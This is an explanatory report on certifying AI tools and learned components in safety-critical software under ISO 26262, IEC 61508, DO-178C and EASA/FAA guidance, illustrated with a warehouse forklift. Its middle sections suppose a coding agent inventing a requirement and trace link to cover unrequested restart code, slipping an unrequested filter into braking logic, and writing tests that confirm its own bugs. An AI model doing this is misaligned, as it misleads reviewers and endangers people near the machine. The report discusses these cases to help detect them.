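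ISO 26262 sets a tool confidence level (TCL) from two judgements. Tool impact is TI1 if an error in the tool can't introduce or hide a fault in the product, and TI2 if it can. Tool error detection runs from TD1, high confidence that the team will prevent or catch the error, to TD3, low confidence. A tool with TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool gets TCL2 at TD2 and TCL3 at TD3. Despite the name, a higher level means the team needs more evidence.

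The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sorts tools into classes T1 to T3, which are unrelated to the forklift's tests of the same names. EL-Sayed (2024), an engineer at the certification company UL Solutions, gives the definitions in slides titled *IEC 61508*. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code. Class T2 tools help with testing or verification and can miss a defect but not create one. Class T3 tools, such as compilers, can put a fault into the product.

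For class T3, the developer needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation, but no supplier can specify what code a language model will write for R1. When that evidence is unavailable, the standard calls for effective measures against failures that the tool causes. For the forklift, that would mean reviewing and testing the code.

EL-Sayed criticises this scheme because its demands don't rise with the SIL and it requires no analysis of the risk from tool errors. A requirements-management tool counts as class T1 and needs no qualification, even if its mistakes affect safety. An agent that only fills in the traceability matrix might also need no qualification, although one false link could hide `resume_after_10s`.

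#### Annex H in the third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508-3 adds Annex H, on confidence in "off-line support tools", meaning tools that developers use before the system runs. IEC's contents list for the 2025 voting draft marks the annex as binding. EL-Sayed's slides show the scheme as it stood in November 2024, so the final values may differ. A team would classify a tool in three steps:

1. Choose an impact class. TIC3 covers tools that generate something and can introduce errors into a safety function. TIC2 covers tools that look for errors and can miss them. TIC1 covers tools whose errors matter little compared with human ones, and these need no qualification.
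2. Decide where the team would catch the tool's errors: on its direct input or output (TD1), on data derived from them (TD2), or in neither place (TD3).
3. Combine both with the safety impact, on a scale of 1 to 4 that appears to follow the SIL. This gives the minimum level of evidence, from TUS-1 to TUS-4.

If an engineer reads `check_distance`, that seems to count as TD1. If the team only compiles the code and tests the truck, TD2 looks closer. For a TIC3 tool, such as an agent that writes code, the draft requires:

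| Safety impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| 2 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-2 |
| 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |
| 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-3 | TUS-4 |

At impact 3 and 4, checking all of the output doesn't fully remove the duty. But TUS-1 consists mainly of a usage plan, a classification and user documentation for the tool, and a forklift team could write most of that for a language model. TUS-4 also strongly recommends an architecture specification and module tests with coverage for the tool itself. Producing these for a language model presents the same obstacles as tracing requirements to the person detector's weights.

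### The forklift's agent under each scheme

The DO-330 column assumes Level C for illustration, and the Annex H column assumes SIL 2.

| What the agent does | DO-330 | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 (2010) | Annex H (2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes `check_distance`, unchecked | Criterion 1, TQL-3 | TCL3 | Class T3 | TUS-2 |
| Writes the tests, unchecked | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL3 | Class T2 | TUS-1 |
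| Fills in the trace links, unchecked | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL3 | Class T1 or T2 | TUS-1 |
| Any of these, with a full independent check | No qualification | TCL1 | Same class, with the check as the safeguard | No qualification |

The unchecked rows are not very promising for a language model. In the talk *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, points out that the model's output is probabilistic, while qualification assumes a predictable tool. Charrier adds that a user may not know how the developer trained the model, how often it misses things or why it gave a particular answer, and concludes that these tools need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

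The last row is therefore the realistic one, and EASA's September 2026 conference paper supports it. It says that AI-based tools in approved aviation organisations may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

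EASA's wording is cautious, and its work on AI tools is still in progress. The words "fully" and "independently" are also hard to satisfy. A reviewer who samples one function in ten hasn't verified the output fully, and a second session with the same language model would be hard to call independent.

### Nvidia's requirements reviewer

Charrier spoke at a June 2026 workshop in London run by ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. At the same workshop, two Nvidia engineers classified a real tool under ISO 26262. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes the tool, a set of language-model agents that review software requirements for Nvidia's vehicle operating system. The agents look for requirements that are incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent, but can't edit anything.

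The engineers rate the tool TI2, because it can mask an error, and TD1, because they expect the team to prevent or catch its mistakes. Together, these ratings give TCL1, which is the engineers' own expected result rather than an assessor's verdict. They add that nobody should use the tool as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

A false negative here is a faulty requirement that the agents pass, which Di Miscio and Saracino treat as a masked error that may surface only late in development. They tune the agents to flag too much rather than too little, since a needless warning means only one more look. For the faults that still get through, they rely on rules about how engineers use the tool and on later development work. The TD1 rating therefore depends mostly on the people and checks around the agents, and is a poor measure of how often the agents miss a fault.

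That can be fragile. Suppose a specification has 100 faulty requirements. Engineers reading every requirement find 80 of them, and the agents flag 90% of the faults, whether or not the engineers would have found them. Together they miss about 2. If the engineers come to trust the agents and read only what they flag, they miss at least 10. The team can then no longer claim TD1, even though the tool hasn't changed. Di Miscio and Saracino do list complacency among the risks.

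The classification is sound for an assistant whose users still do their own review. It doesn't automatically apply to an agent that writes code, and the engineers don't suggest that it does. They would introduce generation tools only after the review tools have proved reliable.

### How well do models recover trace links?

Creating trace links is a tempting job for an agent because people find it tedious. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*. They gave GPT-5 the requirements and Java code of three projects whose true links were already recorded: a tourism system, a health-records system and Dronology, which controls drones.

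They compared several ways of using the model. In the older method, a search program picks the 20 files most similar to a requirement and the model judges each one. In the single-agent method, the model reads the whole codebase, with instructions to prefer false links over missed ones. In the debate method, one agent argues for links, another argues against them, and a third decides. Precision is the share of proposed links that are right, and recall is the share of true links that the method finds:

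| Method | Average precision | Average recall | Dronology: links proposed | Dronology: true links missed, of 393 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search first | 43.6% | 42.3% | 206 | 298 |
| Single agent | 17.8% | 80.9% | 1,499 | 119 |
| Debate | 24.5% | 71.0% | 752 | 195 |

Dronology has 10,488 possible pairs of a requirement and a file. If an engineer needs two minutes for each pair, checking all of them takes about 350 hours. Checking the single agent's proposals takes 50 hours, which saves a lot of time for somebody rebuilding the links of an old project. But the proposals omit nearly a third of the true links, so the resulting matrix would be incomplete.

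Banerjee and colleagues prioritize recall, as researchers in this field usually do, because a missed link is hard to find later. That is the right priority when the warehouse floor changes, since a missing link means a test that nobody repeats. Precision matters more when searching for orphans, because an orphan shows up as an empty cell and a false link fills that cell. In these tests, more than half of the proposed links were wrong even with the most precise method in the table.

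The model dates from August 2025, so current ones may do better, but other studies had similar results. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports recall of about 60–70% and concludes that this is too low for use without human oversight. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) found high precision with older models, but recall of only 47–75%. It also describes "phantom links" to code that the documentation mentioned but the researchers hadn't supplied. A short program can catch these by checking that both ends of every link exist.

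### Links written to fit finished code

A more serious problem is a plausible link added after the code was written. Suppose the agent has written `resume_after_10s` and the team asks it to complete the matrix. The agent adds a requirement, R8, that the truck resume once the path has been clear for 10 s, then links the function to R8 and writes a test. Every cell is now full, and the coverage report shows no gaps because R8's test runs the function.

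This is a likely use, since Charrier lists writing requirements for existing code as something AI tools can do. DO-178C doesn't forbid it, because a team may add trace links late.

The rule on derived requirements should catch R8. Because R8 has no parent, the team has to send it to the safety assessors, who know that people bend down in front of stopped trucks. The agent could avoid this by linking R8 to R1, and a reviewer would then have to judge whether R1 calls for an automatic restart. IEC 61508 offers a firmer check. Under the 61508 Association's template, any requirement added after the team has finalized the specification should have a change request. If the team finalizes it before the agent starts, R8's date is enough to identify it as a late addition.

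But someone who knows the hazards must read each new requirement and compare it with the warehouse rather than the code. This could be a lot of reading if the agent invents requirements freely.

A team can also create the trace links before writing the code. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes a coding assistant that Amazon Web Services built with the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. AUMOVIO's engineers cite requirement numbers in the comments on each function. Before the model writes the code, the assistant's software looks up the full text of those requirements and gives it to the model along with the function's name and inputs. *ReqToCode* (2026) likewise objects that all methods of recovering links work backward from finished code, and proposes building the links into the code's structure.

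The order of work helps, but a requirement number in a code comment shows only which requirement the model received. Someone still has to check the function against that requirement.

### Functions that nobody requested

Agents may also add behaviour without inventing a requirement for it. To reduce needless stops, an agent might write the braking condition as `distance <= 3100 and seen_twice`, so that the truck ignores anything that appears in only one scan. This is the dust filter described earlier, which used up 0.1 m of the half-metre margin, but here it appears only as `and seen_twice` within a line of code.

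The backward links won't reveal it, because the line properly belongs to R1. Statement coverage won't either, since a test with a person standing still, who appears in both scans, runs the line. Decision coverage adds only a test with an empty aisle. MC/DC catches it because the testers must show that `seen_twice` can change the outcome by itself, which requires a test with a person at 3 m who appears in only one scan. The truck should brake under the low-level requirement, but it doesn't, so the test fails.

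At Levels B and C, where DO-178C doesn't require MC/DC, the team depends on a reviewer who compares the line with the low-level requirement and asks where `seen_twice` came from. That takes a minute for one line. Level D requires neither MC/DC nor this review, so an agent's additions could pass unless a requirements-based test happened to exercise them.

### One agent for both code and tests

Suppose the agent writes `distance <= 310` as if the scanner reported centimetres, when it actually reports millimetres. The truck then won't brake until the person is 0.31 m away. If the same agent also writes the tests, they will probably check that the brakes come on at 310 and stay off at 311, and both will pass with full coverage.

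Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs that language models had written for three public sets of Python tasks, then had five models write tests for those programs. When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, the tests found about 14% of the faults. When it saw only the task description, in a fresh conversation, its tests found 25%.

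Line coverage didn't reveal the problem, because the tests ran an average of 95–99% of the lines in both cases. Neither asking the models to reason in steps nor showing them the description next to the code removed the gap. Adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone. Once the models could see an implementation, they seem to have treated it as the specification. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same problem with a text-comparison function, where the model's test asserted the buggy output as the intended result.

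The absolute figures need some caution because Konstantinou and colleagues discarded the easiest faults, kept the hardest one for each task, and used mostly small, cheap models. The difference between the two conditions is the stronger finding. Detection was also low in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), where tests from language models found at most about 30% of faults, even when the researchers supplied inputs that trigger the fault and a description of the intended behaviour.

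*SafeFlow* (Jelidi, Kajmakovic and colleagues), a poster from the Austrian research centre Pro2Future and Siemens, reports 93% correctness for test code that a language model wrote for industrial controllers. But correct test code can still miss faults, so a higher score for correctness can hide missed faults.

The existing rule requires testers to derive their tests from the requirements, and for the most critical aviation software someone other than the author must do some of the checks. A team can easily follow the first part by giving R1 to a fresh session that never sees the code. By the measurements above, this still leaves most of the hard faults undetected. The stopping test with a dummy doesn't depend on how any model interprets the units. A truck that starts to brake at 0.31 m travels 0.6 m before the brakes take hold, so it hits the dummy at full speed. Such tests need a truck,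 a closed aisle and an afternoon, so a team can't run one for every function.

### Reviewers who can't keep pace

All of these remedies give people more work. Suppose the agent writes 2,000 lines of code a day and a careful reviewer can check 400. The team then needs five reviewers for one agent, or the agent can run only one day in five. Real projects already have a backlog. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that comparing all the related documents in a large project involves tens of millions of pairs and would take tens of thousands of engineering days by hand.

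None of the three standards measures how attentively a reviewer reads, and a signature looks the same after a minute's review as after an hour's. EASA recognises the general problem when it says that simply placing a human in the loop isn't enough. An assessor who samples the reviewed code may find things the reviewers missed, but by then the backlog has already made the reviews less careful.

If a team has a second agent review the first one's work and uses its verdict to reduce human review, the tool rules apply. Under DO-330, the second agent meets criterion 2 and needs qualification at TQL-4 or TQL-5. Under ISO 26262, the team loses the human check that justified TD1. Neither scheme stops a team from adding an AI reviewer on top of a full human review, which is how Nvidia's engineers present theirs.

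Conventional checking programs are easier to justify, because they do the same thing every time and suppliers sell qualification evidence for them. AUMOVIO's assistant has a `verify` tool of this kind, which compares code with a fixed set of patterns for safe programming. Developers can run it themselves, so checking doesn't depend on the model that wrote the code. In a two-week trial with nine developers, it was the tool they reported using most, including on code they had written by hand.

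Such a checker can detect that a function uses a pointer without checking it first, but not that 310 should be 3,100. The generated C code even scored better than AUMOVIO's own production code. However, the model had been given the checker's rules in its instructions, and Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that the higher score reflects what the checker measures rather than better code. They say that production use still needs established analysis tools.

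The forklift's guard is a favourable case because it might be only a few hundred lines, which one engineer could check against the requirements in a day. The team could also plant a few known faults, such as a wrong unit or a stray `seen_twice`, and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer misses half of them, the team has no good reason to call the agent's output fully verified.

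## What have aviation authorities said and approved?

In aviation, engineers can propose substitutes for trace links, but an authority has to accept them. EASA in Europe and the FAA in the United States have published a good deal about learned systems, but their documents carry very different weight.

DO-178C is a means of compliance, a method that EASA and the FAA both accept for showing that software meets the rules. Unlike a regulation, it is not binding. If no accepted method fits, the authority and the developer can agree on one for a single project. EASA records the agreement in a special condition or a certification review item, and the FAA records it in an issue paper. Proposals and guidance are not binding either, but they show what an authority will probably ask for. Neither authority appears to have adopted a binding rule on how to trace a learned component's behaviour to its requirements.

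### EASA's guidance for early projects

EASA published Issue 2 of its AI concept paper in March 2024. The paper sets objectives for learned systems and suggests ways to meet them. EASA states that the paper is not definitive guidance and doesn't guarantee approval, but the agency can refer to it in a certification project.

EASA sorts AI systems by how much people hand over to them. EASA describes four levels:

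- Level 0: the system gathers or analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision.
- Level 1: it assists a person, who makes the decisions.
- Level 2: it can decide and act while a person oversees it.
- Level 3: it acts with little or no human intervention.

These levels are separate from the DAL. The taxiway-sign reader that Dmitriev and colleagues tested would probably be Level 1, because it only informs the pilot. The forklift dispatcher sends trucks out by itself, so it would be Level 2 if somebody supervises it and Level 3 if not.

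Issue 2 covers only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept no learned component containing items at DAL A or B. EASA also limits early applications to supervised learning done before the system enters service.

For traceability, EASA asks for records of data and training instead of links to code. The developer should document the path from raw data through the training runs to the deployed model, so that an engineer or auditor can find out how a particular version was produced. This is much like the forklift team's record of training run 41. A developer who wants credit for the training software, by arguing that the training process reliably produces a safe model, should qualify that software as a tool. EASA prefers that developers rely on this software as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. Moving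 that model to a different processor requires a new analysis of which objectives the change affects.

EASA treats explainability as two needs. Pilots need to understand an output well enough to act on it, and engineers and certifiers need enough technical detail to trace and justify the model's behaviour. The second comes closest to a backward trace link. For an image network, a developer might supply heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. Heatmaps for the forklift's detector might show that yellow vests strongly affected its answers, but only in the pictures somebody chose to examine.

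EASA asks for explanation only to "an appropriate extent". When nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. A developer may therefore be able to comply with a network that nobody can trace, if other measures limit the harm.

EASA's guidance gives three purposes for data recording: checking that people are using the system safely, continuing the safety assessment in service, and investigating accidents. All three come after approval, so the recordings can supplement the development records but not replace them.

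The agency's advice to other authorities is similar. In its September 2026 conference paper, it suggests questions for regulators to ask a developer, including how the datasets were chosen and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment, but none about a link to code.

### The proposed rules

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The agency consults on such notices before it issues formal opinions and decisions, so this one is not yet binding.

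The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. It allows supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA plans to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid AI and generative AI.

A drone website's summary, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, lists four exclusions:

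- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning in service
- hybrid AI with a high safety impact
- AI verification tools whose output no person checks independently

If the first item is accurate, the proposal may be slightly more permissive than EASA's earlier position, because excluding only catastrophic failures (DAL A) could leave room for DAL B. A secondary summary isn't enough evidence for developers to rely on that. EASA itself has said only that it will limit criticality at first.

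According to the same summary, a developer would work out an assurance level between AL2 and AL6 from each hazard's severity and likelihood. Severity runs from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no impact, and likelihood runs from frequent to extremely improbable. "Extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours. By the rule for failure-free operation, an operator would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support that figure from experience alone, so the evidence would have to come mostly from design and analysis.

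EASA explains the traceability demands in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article. Developers would have to define the operational domain, show that their data represent it, keep the training, validation and test sets independent, and be able to trace the data. Organisations would also set performance indicators for a system in service, watch for deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. They could update a model only by training it offline and putting the new version through a documented change process.

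#### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants something stricter. In the same article, it argues that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It sees no reason to accept less understanding of a system because it is labelled AI.

The last point is hard to dispute, and EASA agrees that AI must not lower safety expectations. But a rule against any system whose processing nobody can follow would exclude practically every deep network, even one that only suggests a radio frequency. EASA allows such a network where a failure would do little harm, and sets stricter requirements as the potential harm increases. The pilots' objection is much stronger for functions that a crew couldn't override in time, and EASA's initial limits exclude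 many of those.

#### The missing second proposal

NPA 2025-07 doesn't connect its specifications to the regulations on aircraft design, operations or air traffic management. EASA promised a second proposal in 2026 to make that connection. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, starting with the one on initial airworthiness, which covers the approval of new aircraft designs.

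EASA had not published the second proposal by the end of May 2026, when its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* page listed only one proposal for the year, on aerodromes. In September, EASA's conference paper still mentioned only the 2025 notice. The same week, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was "moving toward domain-specific requirements". Work was therefore continuing, but a developer applying that month would still have had to agree on the details project by project.

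### Reinforcement learning and advanced automation

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of facts and rules) and Level 3 systems. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Issue 03 covers more than the 2025 proposal but has less force because it is draft guidance.

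*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also reports that, in the draft, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. The agency aims instead to limit the uncertainty by declaring where the system may operate and adding protection around it.

At Level 3, where there may be no human watching, EASA proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the human supervisor's job. If that system is conventional software, it has the same strengths and limits as the forklift's laser guard.

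The draft also introduces a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally looked at what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the draft, if a developer shows that a system makes flying safer overall, an EASA board could decide, case by case, to lower the system's assurance level by one. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

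If the floor allowed a function to drop from Level C to Level D, DO-178C would no longer require trace links to low-level requirements and code for the software running the network. The benefit would have to be real and well measured to justify that. EASA suggests collecting experience in "shadow operations". A landing aid, for instance, could run during ordinary flights without influencing them, and engineers could compare its output with what the crew did. This would show how often the aid was right, but not whether pilots who relied on it would become less attentive.

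The three EASA documents compare as follows:

| | Issue 2 (March 2024) | NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance | Proposed specifications | Draft guidance |
| Methods | Mainly supervised learning | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| Human role | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1 and 2 | Adds Level 3 |
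| Traceability | From data and training runs to each model version | Traceable data and operating records | Operational domain as a proxy |
| Language models | Left to later issues | Left to a later extension | Included, with strict limits on criticality |

### Where language models stand with EASA

In 2024, EASA classified language models as hybrid AI, the category for systems that mix learning with explicit knowledge, and postponed guidance on them. Waller's slide presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, given during the consultation on the 2025 proposal, still used them as an example of hybrid AI. The classification matters because the proposal leaves hybrid AI for later or, as the drone website interprets it, excludes hybrid AI when the safety impact is high.

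Proposed Issue 03 adds language models, but its scope is limited to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. A system that uses a language model only to look up faults for one type of aircraft could fit that description. An agent with command-line access and an open-ended task would be much harder to fit, even if it used the same model.

EASA's most relevant project is with Lufthansa Group, on a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model. They worked under an innovation partnership contract, which is for research and is not a route to approval. EASA (2025) scheduled a presentation of the project for 28 August at its AI Days conference in Cologne. The agenda includes no findings, and EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work doesn't mention the project. The project is evidence that EASA takes this use seriously, but it doesn't show whether the agency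 would accept such a tool or on what terms.

Waller's slides list troubleshooting support under aircraft maintenance, so presumably a mechanic describes a fault and the model suggests causes. Under EASA's position on tools, whether the model needs qualification would depend on whether the mechanic fully and independently verifies its answer. The mechanic can easily check a suggested cause against the maintenance manual, but noticing that the model has left out the real cause is harder, because the mechanic would have to work through the fault without the model's help.

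### Has EASA approved a learned system?

EASA expected a first approval in 2025. Guillaume Soudain, who runs the agency's AI programme, said its framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system that year (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied, and predicted the first formal approvals by the end of the year.

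EASA's September 2026 summary mentions no such approval and describes AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry is exploring. Ryan reported that month on cockpit systems demonstrated in Cologne, but a demonstration doesn't require a certificate. Certification projects are often confidential, so EASA may have approved something without publicity. But it would be odd for the agency to omit its first approval from a summary meant to show other regulators its approach.

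Andrew Mitchell of the flying school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve the more autonomous Level 2 and supervised Level 3 systems before 2035, or unsupervised Level 3 systems before 2050. These dates are second-hand, and they may be outdated because EASA has already proposed specifications for Level 2.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA began to examine learned systems in about 2021 and held technical meetings with industry over the next two years. It published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's strategy as the reverse of EASA's. EASA writes general guidance before it approves anything, while the FAA wants to learn from real applications and standardise afterwards. The roadmap contains principles but no detailed certification rules. Under these principles, developers should use existing processes unless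 they are clearly inadequate, and start with functions whose failure does little harm.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It will consider learned AI first. Test results for a fixed model still apply to the version in service. EASA makes the same distinction, so developers face the same policy from both agencies on this point.

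Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that FAA certification will require developers to show that "AI decisions are traceable to requirements" and that people can understand or oversee them. This is the engineers' summary, not a quotation from the FAA. Taken literally, it would rule out most neural networks, but it appears under a principle about not treating AI as a person, whose main point is that designers and developers remain accountable for what a system does.

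The sentence is therefore weak evidence of policy. It more plausibly means that each requirement must be linked to evidence about the network's behaviour, and that somebody must be accountable for the result. The FAA accepted this approach in the one case that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in detail.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can work this out but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a small neural network instead. The company and the FAA chose it as a trial because the stakes were low. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is Level D.

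Collins began with a white paper that described:

- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it should work
- the training data, how the company collected and selected them, and the tools and settings it used in training
- test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's other requirements

The FAA reviewed this evidence under its existing rules and agreed with Collins on how the company could show compliance. An approved issue paper records the agreement, which applies to several technical standard orders (the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of aircraft equipment). The network had to meet the normal requirements even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

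This is the firmest acceptance of a learned component by either authority in these sources, but it is an agreement about method. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the case shows authorities can certify such networks under existing processes, but they don't report that the FAA has approved a product containing this one. Darren Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant.

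The case supports the argument by Dmitriev and colleagues that a network can comply at Level D. Collins supplied more than that level demands of ordinary software, including the extra items that Cofer had separately recommended. The case didn't test what the FAA would accept in place of the missing links at Level C.

The requirements were also unusually easy to write. The network replaces a calculation that engineers already understand, so they can run the original algorithm on any inputs and compare its answer with the network's. They can generate as many test cases as computing time allows and measure each error in feet. The forklift's person detector has no such reference. The Collins method should therefore carry over best to other networks that imitate a slow but trusted calculation. It helps much less with networks that interpret camera images, and less still with a language model whose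 task has many acceptable answers.

### Six characteristics of a trained model

In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics that it wants developers to turn into requirements and support with evidence. The table applies them to a cruise-level adviser. The numbers in the table are invented and don't come from Collins.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|
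| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the modelling data | Within 100 ft of the full calculation |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Inside: never above the aircraft's maximum altitude. Outside: give no advice |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | Average of no more than 40 ft on new flights |
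| Level of confidence | How good the output is, as a statistical measure | 95% confidence that fewer than 3 flights in 10,000 are more than 500 ft out |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | 1% more weight moves the advice by no more than 200 ft |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Data for every combination of weight and temperature, in small steps |

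About 10,000 independent test flights with no error above 500 ft would satisfy the fourth row. Each row can go into a traceability matrix that links a requirement directly to a test result for the deployed network, without tracing it through the weights. This seems a good substitute when the network turns a few numbers into another number.

The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour, however, covers only outputs for inputs outside the ODD, while DO-178C is concerned with any function that nobody requested, wherever it occurs. A forklift detector that looks for yellow vests can do so inside its ODD, so its output would count as intended behaviour under the FAA's definition. The developer would have to catch the fault through one of the other characteristics, for example by finding gaps in the data on how people dress.

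Some of the list is also hard to apply to language models. An engineer can raise an aircraft's weight by 1% or make a photograph slightly darker, but there is no obvious equivalent for the text of an order note, since adding the word "not" changes very little of the text but should reverse the answer.

### The dispute over ED-324

The FAA's characteristics describe the finished model, which is why the agency objects to ED-324, the draft standard on learning assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on evaluating the deployed model.

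Suppose two teams train detectors for the forklift. One follows every step in the standard, but its network still misses people who kneel. The other keeps poor records and happens to produce a better network. An assessor who looked mainly at the process might prefer the first, and nobody can check that choice by reading the weights. The FAA therefore has a good reason to ask for more direct evidence about a network than about a program.

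But the second team's good score is weak evidence without records showing that its test images weren't in the training set. The draft standard also includes verification of the trained model, so the disagreement is about emphasis. A developer would need both kinds of evidence for a function with strict targets.

EASA, by contrast, worries that ED-324 will arrive too late for its rulemaking. It also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft, to follow the learned component from start to finish, and to reflect experience from a wide range of projects.

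Until EASA and the FAA agree on a common method, a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep learned components out of aircraft altogether. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which the two authorities recognise each other's findings. In the meantime, they advise companies to build learned components as separate modules that can meet whichever authority's demand is stricter. Such a module would need traceable data and training records for EASA, and measured properties of the deployed model for the FAA.

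## What have industrial and automotive standards bodies and assessors said?

A forklift needs no approval from an agency like EASA before it goes on sale. Its manufacturer works to published standards, and an assessor judges whether the evidence meets them. The committees that write the standards therefore largely determine how learned components are treated. Only one technique in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 has artificial intelligence in its name. ISO/IEC covered the subject more fully in technical report TR 5469, published in January 2024. A technical report sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it.

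### Three classes of technology

ISO/IEC sorts AI components by how far developers can apply existing safety standards to them:

- Class I: developers can build and review the component under existing standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover it only partly, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III: existing standards don't cover it, and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

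A component's class depends on what engineers can establish about it, not on whether it was trained. The two-neuron network that sets the truck's braking distance could be Class I, because an engineer can analyse every weight and verify the result. One product can contain components of different classes. ISO/IEC puts the software libraries that do a network's arithmetic in Class I, and considers deep-learning models more likely to be Class II or III.

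The boundary between Classes II and III is hard to draw because it depends on whether good enough methods exist. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a response to the ISO/IEC report, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. A manufacturer that claims Class II therefore has to show that its extra methods work for the component in question, since ISO/IEC accepts that their effectiveness varies by application.

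### Usage levels

The second part of the scheme is the component's role. The forklift examples are additions to ISO/IEC's definitions:

| Usage level | Role of the AI component | On the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | The person detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that warns staff of a dirty lens |
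| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | The agent that writes `check_distance` |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | An agent that writes the code for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The dispatcher |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A model that drafts invoices on a separate computer |

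Class I components can follow existing standards at every level. At Levels A1 to C, Class II components need an appropriate set of extra requirements, and in 2024 ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set for Class III. The class makes no difference at Level D, because the component is kept separate from the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which a component may keep learning in service.

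### Where the person detector falls

ISO/IEC works through an example very similar to the forklift. A driverless truck carries materials around a warehouse, and its cameras feed a neural network that estimates how far away each point in the picture is. Conventional software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional view and stops the truck if anything is too near. ISO/IEC assigns the network to Level A1, because the system can stop the truck automatically, and to Class II, because developers can find methods for each property the network needs.

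The forklift's detector is also Level A1, and probably Class II. The example is easier than it looks because the network only measures distance, so it can treat a person and a pallet alike, as the old laser scanner did. ISO/IEC's other example, a car's camera system, is a better match because its network has to recognise pedestrians. The camera system is also Class II at Level A1, and the first question listed for it is how to specify a pedestrian's appearance in an image.

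According to ISO/IEC, existing standards for protective sensors already break person detection down into requirements that developers can trace, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Developers can use these requirements whatever technology produces the value. For example, if the distance network may overestimate by up to 0.1 m, the team sets `check_distance` to brake at a reading of 3.2 m, so that the true distance is at least 3.1 m. The team can link this requirement to a test without referring to people. However, it doesn't help distinguish people from pallets, which is what the warehouse's managers bought the camera to do.

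### Where the dispatcher falls

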